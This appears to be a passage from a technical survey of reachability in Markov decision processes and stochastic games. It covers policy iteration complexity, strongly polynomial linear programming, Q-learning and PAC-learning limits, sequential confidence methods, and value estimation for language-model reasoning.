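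Suppose that a positive number of runs start in every state outside T, and let n be the number of these states. The *simplex method*, Dantzig's algorithm for linear programs, moves between corners of the region that the inequalities describe. The quantities in the dual are the flow of each action and the number of runs abandoned in each state, and at most n of them are positive at a corner of the dual region. Since runs start in each of the n states, each state has at least one positive quantity, and therefore exactly one. A corner is thus a memoryless deterministic policy with the option of giving up. Walking and returning forever is not a corner, because it would require infinitely many walks.

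The flow can also be used for questions about several targets at once, since the probability of reaching each target is a linear function of it. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* considers a device with two kinds of failure. One action leads to them with probabilities 0.005 and 0.005, the other with 0.009 and 0.001. The device runs twice, independently but with the same choice of action. The probability that it fails in the same way both times is p₁² + p₂², where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure probabilities. This is not linear, but three ordinary reachability problems are enough to bound its worst case. They give p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.01, p₁ ≤ 0.009 and p₂ ≤ 0.005 under every policy. Within these limits p₁² + p₂² is largest at p₁ = 0.009 and p₂ = 0.001, where it is 0.000082. The paper studies which weighted sum to bound next, because each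 such bound takes a lot of computation on a large model.

### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration works with policies directly. For reachability it goes as follows:

1. Start with any memoryless deterministic policy.
2. Compute its probability x(s) of reaching the target from every state s. To do so, set x to 0 in the states from which the policy cannot reach the target, and solve the linear equations for the others.
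3. In every state, compute the average of x over the next states for each action. If the largest average exceeds x(s), switch to an action that attains it. Otherwise keep the current action.
4. If no action changed, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Suppose the robot starts by jumping in A and returning in B.

| Round | Policy in A and B | Value of A | Value of B | Strict improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
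| 1 | jump, return | 0.4 | 0.4 | climb in B, 0.46 |
| 2 | jump, climb | 0.4 | 0.5 | walk in A, 0.5 |
| 3 | walk, climb | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |

In the first round, walking ties with jumping in A, and in the last round, returning ties with climbing in B. Step 3 ignores both ties. A program that switched actions at the last tie would replace an optimal policy with the endless loop, whose value is 0 in both rooms. Jumping and climbing are strict improvements on the loop, so the program would move to the policy of round 2, then to that of round 3, then back to the loop, and would never stop.

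Policy iteration never lowers a value if it switches actions only where the switch is a strict improvement. Let x(s) be the value of state s under the old policy. Under the new policy, the average of x over the next states is at least x(s) in every state s. With probability 1, a run that never reaches the target ends up in a set of states that it cannot leave and keeps revisiting. In a state s of this set where x is largest, the average cannot exceed x(s), so all successors of s have the same value. Repeating this argument for the successors shows that x is constant on the set. No action in the set was therefore a strict improvement, so the old policy took the same actions there and never left the set either, which means that x is 0 on it. With probability 1, a run of the new policy therefore reaches either the target or a state where x is 0. Since the average of x never falls along the way,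 the new policy reaches the target from s with probability at least x(s).

The value strictly rises at every state where the action changed, so no policy repeats. Since there are finitely many policies, the method stops. No action's average then exceeds x(s) at any state s, so B(x) ≤ x, and fixed point induction gives V ≤ x. Because x is the value of an actual policy, it equals V. Values of 0.8 in both rooms satisfy the Bellman equation, but the method cannot stop there because no policy has those values.

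### How many rounds policy iteration needs

The proof only limits the number of rounds to the number of policies, which is exponential. Much better bounds exist for discounted rewards. As Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, recount, Ye proved that with n states, m actions in total and discount factor γ, policy iteration stops after at most a constant times

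(mn / (1 − γ)) · log(n / (1 − γ))

rounds. Hansen and colleagues improved this bound and extended the analysis to games with two players.

For a fixed γ the bound is polynomial, but reachability has no discounting, and imitating it with discounting can require a γ extremely close to 1. In the earlier choice between jumping and tossing a coin until it shows 20 heads in a row, 1 − γ had to be below 0.0000007. With 22 states and 23 actions, mn/(1 − γ) then exceeds 700 million. Yet the controller has only one choice to make, so policy iteration evaluates at most two policies.

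Policy iteration needs exponentially many rounds on some processes. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) traces the first examples to Fearnley in 2010, for average rewards, and to Hollanders and colleagues in 2012, for discounted rewards. Both relied on random transitions. For deterministic processes, the best lower bound was quadratic, and a polynomial upper bound still seemed possible.

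Zhong and Ye showed that policy iteration can take exponentially many rounds, using a process that makes it count in binary. Two groups of states each store the same number, with each bit encoded by a choice of action. The rewards make a bit change from 0 to 1 exactly when all lower bits are 1, and make the gain from setting it exceed the loss from resetting the lower ones. Each increase of the counter is therefore an improvement, so policy iteration goes through all the numbers in order. In the simplest version, a counter with d bits uses 118d + 9 states, with at most two actions in each. A process with 4,729 states has a 40-bit counter, and policy iteration takes more than a trillion rounds on it. The discount factor differs from 1 by less than 4⁻ᴺ, where N is the number of states, so Ye's bound is exponential here as well.

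Large rewards are not essential. With whole-number rewards from 0 to 88, the number of rounds still grows faster than any polynomial.

Reachability is easy in these examples because every action has a certain outcome, which leaves only a search for a path. The earlier reduction from discounted rewards to reachability turns them into hard reachability problems. It shrinks every policy's value in every state by the same factor, so all comparisons between actions stay the same and policy iteration goes through the same policies. Policy iteration can therefore need exponentially many rounds for reachability too.

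Changing fewer actions at a time can help. *Dantzig's rule* switches one action per round, the one with the largest improvement in any state, and then evaluates the new policy. Post and Ye proved in 2015 that this takes polynomially many rounds on deterministic discounted processes, whatever the discount factor. Howard's method instead switches every state to its best action at once, using the same old values, and Zhong and Ye call its exponential disadvantage a "price" of algorithmic anarchy. The reduction also preserves the order of the improvements, so Dantzig's rule remains fast on the reachability versions of Zhong and Ye's examples.

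### Polynomial and strongly polynomial time

Linear programming avoids this worst case. It computes exact reachability probabilities in polynomial time, so the problem is in the complexity class P. The guarantee goes back to Khachiyan's analysis of the ellipsoid method, which encloses a solution in a series of shrinking ellipsoids. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that this bound is only *weakly* polynomial. The number of arithmetic operations may grow with the number of digits in the input. If an engineer replaces the robot's jump probability of 0.4 with a measured value that has a thousand decimal places, the operations take longer, and the method may also need more of them.

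A *strongly polynomial* algorithm uses only additions, subtractions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons, and the count of these operations is at most polynomial in how many numbers the input contains, regardless of their length. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear exchange markets* adds the usual second condition, that intermediate numbers stay polynomial in length. Without it, a few operations could require an enormous amount of work. For example, squaring 2 a hundred times in succession takes a hundred multiplications, but the result has about 10³⁰ binary digits.

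Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm was one of the main open problems in optimisation for decades. It was still open in February 2026, and Natura (2026) proposed approaching it by bounding the number of steps a certain family of methods needs. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, and Huiberts reported it within days.

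The linear program for reachability has one number for each possible transition, plus a few constants. Solving it exactly therefore takes a number of operations that depends only on the size of the model, and the thousand decimal places no longer add operations. The same applies to discounted rewards when γ is part of the input, which Ye's bound does not cover.

Lu and colleagues adapted one component of the algorithm to find a fixed point of any operator that, like the Bellman operator, never increases the largest entrywise difference between two vectors. The method proposes a vector, checks only whether the operator would raise or lower each entry, and uses the results to choose the next proposal. If the operator shrinks distances by a factor of 1 − 2⁻ᵇ, applying it repeatedly can take about 2ᵇ rounds to reach a good approximation, while this search takes time polynomial in b, the number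 of entries and the number of digits required. The proven limit on the number of proposals grows with the 60th power of the number of entries, so the result is of theoretical interest only.

On the same day, OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture held that any two corners of a region described by linear inequalities are connected by a path along the edges whose number of steps is polynomial in the number of inequalities and variables. Huiberts concludes that a simplex method that visits only exact corners cannot run in polynomial time on all linear programs. But the flow program of a Markov decision process does have short paths. Starting from any corner, the controller can switch states to giving up one at a time until it abandons every run immediately, and can then introduce the actions of any other corner one at a time. Runs still end with probability 1 at every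 stage, so this path passes only through corners and has at most 2n steps. The exponential examples for policy iteration show that a sensible rule for choosing improvements may still not follow such a short path.

### Adding an opponent

A *reachability game* models a system that faces an adversary as well as chance. The maximising player picks the action in some states, an opponent who wants to keep the process out of T picks it in the others, and chance decides the transitions. Condon analysed these games in 1992 under the name *simple stochastic games*. The Bellman equation has a maximum in the maximising player's states and a minimum in the opponent's. The value is still the least non-negative solution, and both players have optimal memoryless deterministic policies.

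Suppose the opponent controls the robot in room B. The equations are

a = max(b, 0.4) and b = min(a, 0.3 + 0.4b).

The equations hold for any common value from 0.4 to 0.5, and the correct value is 0.4. If the robot walks to B, the opponent always sends it back, so the robot has to jump.

The linear program no longer works after this change. The condition for B would be b ≥ min(a, 0.3 + 0.4b), which means that b ≥ a *or* b ≥ 0.5. The inequalities in a linear program must all hold at once, so the region they describe contains the midpoint between any two of its points. Here a = b = 0.4 meets the condition, and so does a = 0.7 with b = 0.5, but their midpoint, a = 0.55 and b = 0.45, does not.

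An answer is easy to check, though. A good policy for the first player is enough to prove that the value is at least 1/2. Once that policy is fixed, only the opponent has choices left, and linear programming finds the opponent's best reply. A policy for the opponent can prove in the same way that the value is below 1/2. The problem is therefore in both NP and coNP, the classes of questions whose "yes" and "no" answers, respectively, have proofs that a computer can check quickly. Chatterjee, Meggendorfer and colleagues, in *Faster Algorithm for Turn-based Stochastic Games with Bounded Treewidth*, count it among the rare combinatorial problems in both classes for which no polynomial algorithm was known. A randomised algorithm took less than exponential time, but every known deterministic one took exponential time in the worst case.

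In *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (2008), Gurvich and Miltersen proved that reachability games can be solved in polynomial time if and only if games with random moves and long-run average reward can be.

Algorithms are faster when there are few random states. For k fair coin tosses and n states, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen's algorithm needs about k · 2ᵏ · (k log k + n) operations. Lu and colleagues gave an algorithm for average rewards, and hence for reachability, that is strongly polynomial whenever k is fixed. It introduces a discount factor close enough to 1, turns one random state into a terminal state with an unknown value v, and runs the algorithm for k − 1 random states with v as a symbol. When that run has to decide, for example, whether 2v is larger than 0.9, the full algorithm sets v = 0.45, solves the smaller game, and checks whether the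 updated value of the random state is above or below 0.45. This shows on which side of 0.45 the true v lies. Guessing value iteration uses the same test to halve an interval, but here each test settles a comparison for good, so the final answer is exact. Each additional random state roughly squares the running time, which becomes N raised to a multiple of 2ᵏ for a game of size N.

In October 2026 OpenAI published a deterministic algorithm for average-reward games with any number of random states. According to Lu and colleagues, it finds the states with non-negative value in 2 to the power of O((log L)²) steps, where L is the length of the input. This bound is *quasipolynomial*, meaning L raised to a multiple of log L, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential function. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) groups the result with algorithms for parity games,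 in which the winner depends on which states recur forever. A modeller can test whether a reachability value is at least 1/2 by using the earlier coding as an average reward, with −1 in place of 0 for every step outside the target. The value of the game is then non-negative exactly when the probability is at least 1/2. Other rewards test other thresholds, and repeated halving leads to the exact fraction.

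Kalai also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an optimal policy in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. Perfect information means that the players move in turn and both see the current state, as in reachability games.

The fixed point search that Lu and colleagues took from the linear programming paper is enough for such an algorithm. Andersson and Miltersen's equivalence reduces a reachability game to discounted games whose discount factors take polynomially many digits to write down, so b is at most polynomial. The Bellman operator of such a game shrinks distances even though it mixes maxima and minima, so the search finds its fixed point in polynomial time, with enough digits to identify the optimal actions. The result does not cover games in which both players move at the same time, because their Bellman equation has the value of a small matrix game in each state,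 and the players may have to randomise.

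## Learning reachability probabilities from samples

The methods described so far all start from a table of transition probabilities. Such a table may not exist for a new robot, but an engineer can let the robot act, or run a simulator, and record which state comes next. Reinforcement learning is the study of what a program can learn from such trials.

### Replacing the average with one outcome

The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every undecided state s. This is its estimate of the probability of reaching the target if the controller takes a now and acts optimally afterwards. Whenever a leads from s to some state t, the program makes the update

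Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (y − Q(s, a)).

The step size α lies between 0 and 1. The number y is 1 if t is in the target, 0 if t is a dead end, and otherwise the highest estimate Q(t, b) of any action b in t. The Bellman equation averages y over all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The value of y from a single sampled next state equals that average in expectation, so the program does not need to know the transition probabilities. If α = 1/n on the nth trial of a in s, then Q(s, a) is the average of the values of y from all n trials.

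This is Q-learning, a standard method for discounted rewards, with the discount removed and the terminal values held at 1 and 0.

### Two actions that confirm each other

Programs often start with high estimates so that the controller tries every action at least once. Suppose all four estimates in the robot's rooms start at 1. Walking from A always leads to B, so its estimate is updated to y, the higher of the estimates for returning and climbing. The estimate for returning is updated from the one for walking, so both stay at 1. The estimate for jumping falls to 0.4, and the one for climbing falls to 0.3 + 0.4 · 1 = 0.7, because the estimate for B is still 1. A controller that picks the action with the highest estimate then walks back and forth between A and B forever, and further trials cannot correct the estimates.

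Value iteration avoids this by starting from 0, but a learner that starts from 0 can still go wrong, because a lucky outcome can push an estimate above the true value. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and α = 1/n. In the first run the robot walks to B, climbs and reaches G, which sets the estimate for climbing to 1. In the second run it walks, returns, walks and returns again. The estimate for walking rises to 0.5 and then 0.667, and the estimate for returning rises to 0.5 and then 0.583. From then on neither can fall below 0.583, because every update moves one estimate towards a number at least as large as the other estimate. Later climbs will lower the estimate for climbing, but the estimates for both rooms will always stay above their true value of 0.5.

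Merging the two rooms removes the problem, as it did for value iteration, but the learner has to find out that walking and returning never lead outside them.

### When the sampled updates converge

If the undecided states contain no end component, the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) proves this for a controller that tries every action infinitely often and for step sizes whose sum is infinite but whose sum of squares is finite. Setting α = 1/n satisfies both step-size conditions.

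For discounted rewards, the usual proof relies on γ to shrink the errors. Chang and Bansal instead get a shrinking factor from the expected number of steps before the process ends. Let T(s) be the largest such number from state s over all policies, which is finite because no policy can keep the process going forever. Since each action takes one step, the average of T over the undecided next states is at most T(s) − 1. If the error in every state t is at most e · T(t), then after one exact update the error in s is at most e · (T(s) − 1). The bound on the error relative to T(s) therefore falls from e to at most e · (1 − 1/T(s)). The random errors from using single outcomes average out over many trials.

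In the merged robot example, the longest expected run is 1/0.6 steps, so the factor is 0.4. On the earlier slippery floor, where walking from A fails with probability 0.1, the robot can go back and forth for up to 20 steps on average, and the factor is 0.95. If that probability is 0.001, the factor is 0.9995. Convergence is still certain, but it can be very slow when the process is close to having an end component.

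From some point on, the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate is exactly optimal, although the estimates are still converging. The controller that gathers the trials does worse because it keeps taking random actions to explore. The method stores one estimate and one counter per action, while a method that estimates the transition probabilities may need a number for every combination of state, action and next state.

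Chang and Bansal tested the method on nine benchmark models. On the deepest one, where the target is 76 steps away, the plain version's estimate was still 0 instead of 1 after 280 million sampled steps. The effect of a success spread back by only one state per run, and earlier zeros kept the averages low. A second version stores each run and updates the estimates backwards from its end, so one success affects the starting state's estimate immediately. This version came close to the true value on all nine models. A competing method that learns the transition probabilities brought its error below 0.01 on only two of them within 36 hours.

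On six of the nine models, the backward version needed between 5 and 215 sampled steps, but the true value there is 1. The first update of an action uses α = 1, so a single successful run sets the estimate at the starting state to 1, whatever the true probability is. On a seventh model the true value is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 is already close enough. The other two models give a better idea of the effort, with 10,000 steps for a value of 0.551 and 10 million for a value of 0.5. The rival method also computes upper and lower bounds, while the new one does not indicate when its estimate is good enough. Chang and Bansal merged the end components in three of the models before learning began.

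### No number of trials is enough for every process

Convergence in the limit alone is not enough for an engineer to know when to stop. A stronger guarantee would fix the number of trials in advance from the numbers of states and actions, an error ε and a failure probability δ. After that many trials, the learner would return a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. A learner with this guarantee is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

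No learner can offer this for reachability. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, give an example with two buttons. Pressing one leads to the target with probability p, and pressing the other leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. The learner does not know which button is which. Always pressing the first button reaches the target with probability 1, and always pressing the second never reaches it.

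Until a press produces a change, the two buttons look the same. The chance that N presses produce any change is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and for every N there is a p that makes this as small as desired. If the engineer allows a million presses and p is 10⁻⁸, the learner sees a change with probability about 0.01 and otherwise has to guess, so it finds the right button with probability about 0.505. A policy that presses both buttons equally often succeeds only half the time. Q-learning converges here because every press may end the process, but nobody can say how many presses it will need.

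The same example rules out a guarantee for staying out of the dead end forever. Yang and colleagues proved that a temporal-logic task allows PAC learning exactly when its outcome is settled after a fixed number of steps. Reaching the target within 100 steps is such a task, and it can be learned because a transition too rare to show up in the trials has little effect on the probability of success within 100 steps.

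Switching to a discounted reward does not avoid the difficulty. For any known finite process, some γ close enough to 1 preserves the best policy, but a learner would have to choose γ without knowing the probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no single choice of rewards and γ works for every finite process, even if the rewards may depend on the whole history. Suppose action a leads straight to the target and action b leads to a waiting state. If the process never leaves the waiting state, only a succeeds, so the rewards must favour a by some margin. Now suppose the process moves from the waiting state to the target with a tiny probability per step, and a fails with a tiny probability. Action b now succeeds with probability 1 and a does not, but the wait is so long that discounting makes later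 rewards negligible, and the rewards still favour a. Long-run average rewards do preserve the best policy, but a learner can't estimate them with a PAC guarantee either.

### A known lower bound on the probabilities

In the example with the buttons, the learner cannot tell an impossible transition from a very rare one unless it knows a lower bound p on the probability of every possible transition. An action that can leave a set of states then does so with probability at least p, so the probability that it stays inside n times in a row is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. If p = 0.1 and 44 walks from A all end in B, the learner can conclude with 99% confidence that walking from A always leads to B. It can then identify end components and merge them.

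The learner can also turn its counts into bounds. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a safety margin of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) from each frequency observed over n trials. The leftover probability could belong to any next state, so it counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound. Suppose the robot climbs 1,000 times, with 300 successes, 300 failures and 400 stays in B, and jumps 1,000 times, with 400 successes. For δ = 0.01 the margin is 0.051, and the value of the merged rooms lies between 0.38 and 0.62. Jumping might be worth as much as 0.45, above the lower bound of 0.38, so the learner cannot yet rule it out. With 100,000 trials of each action and the same frequencies, the interval is 0.487 to 0.513, and climbing is clearly better.

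Brázdil and colleagues showed that a learner can compute upper and lower bounds without storing transition frequencies. Their algorithm keeps a fixed number of values per action, updates them only after collecting many outcomes, and treats a region as an end component if a run stays there long enough. The result is mainly of theoretical interest, because the algorithm needs enormous numbers of samples even on toy examples.

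A true lower bound p is often unavailable, so Palasamudram and colleagues guess one. In stage k their program sets p, the permitted error and the permitted failure probability all to 2⁻ᵏ. From some stage on, the guess is below the true smallest probability and the stage guarantees hold. Since the failure probabilities have a finite sum, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. There are only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the best value and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal such policy must be optimal. For the robot starting in A the gap is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the error is small enough from stage 4 on.

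This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the learner never determines which stage it needed. In tests on nine benchmark models, the program usually had an optimal policy by stage 2. On one of them, the bounds on the policy's value began to close only around stage 16.

### A bound on the distance to the target

The example with the buttons is also hard because success takes so long. *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications* (Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee, 2024) therefore lets the user specify how long success may take. The *expected conditional distance* of a policy is the expected number of steps until a run enters the target, counting runs that never enter it as 0. The distance of the process is the smallest distance among its optimal policies. The robot that walks and then climbs needs 2.67 steps on average when it succeeds, and it succeeds half the time,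 so its distance is 1.33. Later work divides this by the probability of success, which gives 2.67 and fits the name better.

If successful runs take L steps on average, then at most a fraction ε of them take longer than L/ε steps. A learner can therefore replace the unlimited problem with a step-limited one, which PAC learning can solve. The number of trials is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and targets, and in 1/ε, 1/δ and L.

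The distance can be exponential in the number of states, as in the row where 20 consecutive heads take 2.1 million tosses on average. Svoboda and colleagues proved that the learner can't avoid this exponential dependence. In their example, a long random walk leads to a state with two unlabelled actions, one leading to the target and the other to a dead end. The learner can only guess which is which until the walk first reaches that state.

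The user doesn't need to know the true distance. For any chosen limit ℓ, the guarantee applies to the best policy whose distance is at most ℓ. This guarantee can be weak. In the two-button example with p = 10⁻⁸ and ℓ = 100, a permitted policy reaches the target within 100,000 steps with probability at most 0.001, and after that with probability at most 100/100,000 = 0.001. Every permitted policy therefore succeeds with probability at most 0.002, so for ε = 0.01 the learner may return any of them.

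*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends the idea to games with an opponent. The players have to cooperate while they learn, because otherwise the opponent could end every practice run immediately with a move it would never make in a real game, and neither player would learn anything. Each player runs its own algorithm and sees the state only on its own turns.

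For games, the distance used to set the step limit must be defined carefully. In one example, the opponent can end the game with an action that lets the maximising player win with probability 0.8, or wait with an action that loses with probability 0.001 per step. Waiting forever loses with probability 1, so ending the game is better for the opponent. With a limit of 100 steps, however, waiting looks much better because it loses with probability of only about 0.1. Five natural definitions of distance give at most 2 here, which would suggest a step limit that is far too short. The definition that works takes the maximising player's fastest best reply to each opponent policy and uses the slowest of these replies, which gives a distance of 1,001.

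If the distance is at most L, the players learn with a limit of 2(L + 1)/ε steps. The proven bound on the number of samples grows with L⁷ and with 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error ε multiplies the bound by more than a thousand. For the robot, with L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 80 steps, although the value for four steps is already within 0.04 of the true value.

### Looking at the data again and again

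*Statistical model checking* estimates a system's probabilities from simulated runs. For an MDP with unknown transition probabilities, programs usually sample some runs, compute confidence intervals for those probabilities, calculate bounds on the value, and repeat these steps if the bounds are too far apart. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that most published versions of this loop have a flaw in their correctness proofs.

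A 99% confidence interval misses the true value in 1% of cases if the number of samples was fixed beforehand. A program that checks after every batch and stops once the interval is narrow enough has a chance of being wrong at each check. Kueffner and colleagues show that, for the usual intervals, if the program keeps checking forever and allows the same error probability each time, at least one interval will miss the true value with probability 1.

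One remedy is to divide the allowed error δ among the checks, for example δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second and so on. But if the checks are evenly spaced, the shrinking allowances cancel the benefit of the new samples, and the intervals never become narrow. With a check every 100 samples, the margin given above never falls below about 0.059. Allowances that shrink like 1/i² for the i-th check, or checks that are spaced ever farther apart, avoid this.

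A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the true value. One way to construct it is to simulate a gambler who tests the claim that a jump succeeds with probability q. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each jump at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If it is true, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The program can therefore reject q as soon as the capital exceeds 1/δ, and the values of q that it has not rejected form the interval. Suppose 4 of 10 jumps have succeeded, and the gambler began with no preference among the possible probabilities. The capital is then about 660 for q = 0.9 and about 2.5 for q = 0.7. For δ = 0.01 the threshold is 100, so the program rejects 0.9 and keeps 0.7.

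Their best method, the value test, applies this idea to all next states of an action together, because testing each transition separately would mean splitting the error allowance among them. It then searches for the lowest average value under any remaining distribution, which the Bellman update needs for a lower bound. Because the bounds are valid after every sample, the program can also use them to decide which action to try next.

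Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 320 combinations of model and method, with ten repetitions and a time limit of 120 seconds per run. They assumed that the possible transitions are known and merged the end components first. Each method's score is the number of samples it needs relative to the best method on the same model, averaged over the models.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Value test | 1.3 |
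| Betting test for each transition, no initial preference | 1.5 |
| Best variant of the repeated loop, corrected | 5.9 |
| Reimplementation of a sound method from 2019 | 50 |

The 2019 method therefore needs about 38 times as many samples as the value test. The reported factor of 50 compares the 2019 method with the best method on each model. The value test timed out on one model, and without that model its score is 1.1.

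### Predictors of success in machine learning

In large problems, a neural network can replace the table of estimates. If each update uses the highest estimate in the next state, as Q-learning does, the network approximates the solution of the optimal-control equation. If each update instead uses the estimate for the action the controller takes next, or the final outcome of the run, the network learns the value of that controller.

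For example, suppose the robot chooses each action in a room with probability 1/2. It then reaches G with probability 0.427 from A and 0.455 from B, and a network trained on the outcomes of its runs predicts these numbers, not 0.5. An advantage of evaluating this policy is that the robot eventually jumps or climbs, so the equation has a single solution and estimates that start at 1 do fall.

Agents that learn to reach goals are often trained on discounted control equations. As Palasamudram and colleagues note, standard goal-conditioned learning gives a run that first reaches its goal at step k the reward γᵏ, so the prediction depends on both the chance of success and the time it takes. With γ = 0.9, the value of A is 0.38, less than the earlier 0.422 because this reward also discounts the first step. This 0.38 is below the 0.427 for the robot that acts at random, even though the discounted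 agent has found the optimal policy. None of these numbers is the best achievable chance of success.

*Monte Carlo tree search* combines evaluation and control. It builds a tree of possible futures from the current state and scores each new leaf by a simulated run, 1 if the run reaches the target and 0 if not. With random simulations, the score of a leaf evaluates the random policy. Inside the tree, the search increasingly chooses actions with high scores, which moves the result towards the optimum. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ashok, Brázdil and colleagues, 2018) combines the search with upper and lower bounds so that the answer can be trusted in verification. The bounds require known transition probabilities and merged end components. The tree helps most when success requires a chain of unlikely events, because later simulations can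 start from the middle of the chain.

A language model that solves a problem step by step fits the same framework. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next piece, and the target is a finished solution with a correct answer. To estimate the probability that a partial solution leads to a correct answer, a program can have the model complete it many times and take the fraction of completions that are correct. A network trained on such results predicts the same probability. Both methods evaluate a fixed policy, the model's current way of continuing, so a low estimate may mean that the partial solution contains a fatal mistake, or only that this model rarely finds the remaining steps. Because the text only gets longer, no unfinished state recurs, and with a limit on the length the Bellman equation has a single solution.

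Such an evaluation can still improve the policy. If the program generates several continuations and keeps the one with the highest estimate, it carries out one round of policy iteration for that step. In the robot's rooms, one such round turns the random policy into the optimal one, because walking is worth more than jumping (0.455 against 0.4) and climbing more than returning (0.482 against 0.427). But when the estimates come from few samples, the highest one is too high on average. If ten continuations all have a true chance of 0.5 and the program estimates each from eight completions, the highest estimate is about 0.76 on average. The program needs fresh completions of the chosen continuation to find out that its chance is still 0.5.

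Training the model itself on the outcomes aims to solve the control problem. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, which gives thresholds for γ, does this. Each change to the model changes its policy, while the earlier success estimates still describe the old one. A predictor trained on the old model's solutions therefore needs solutions from the new model.
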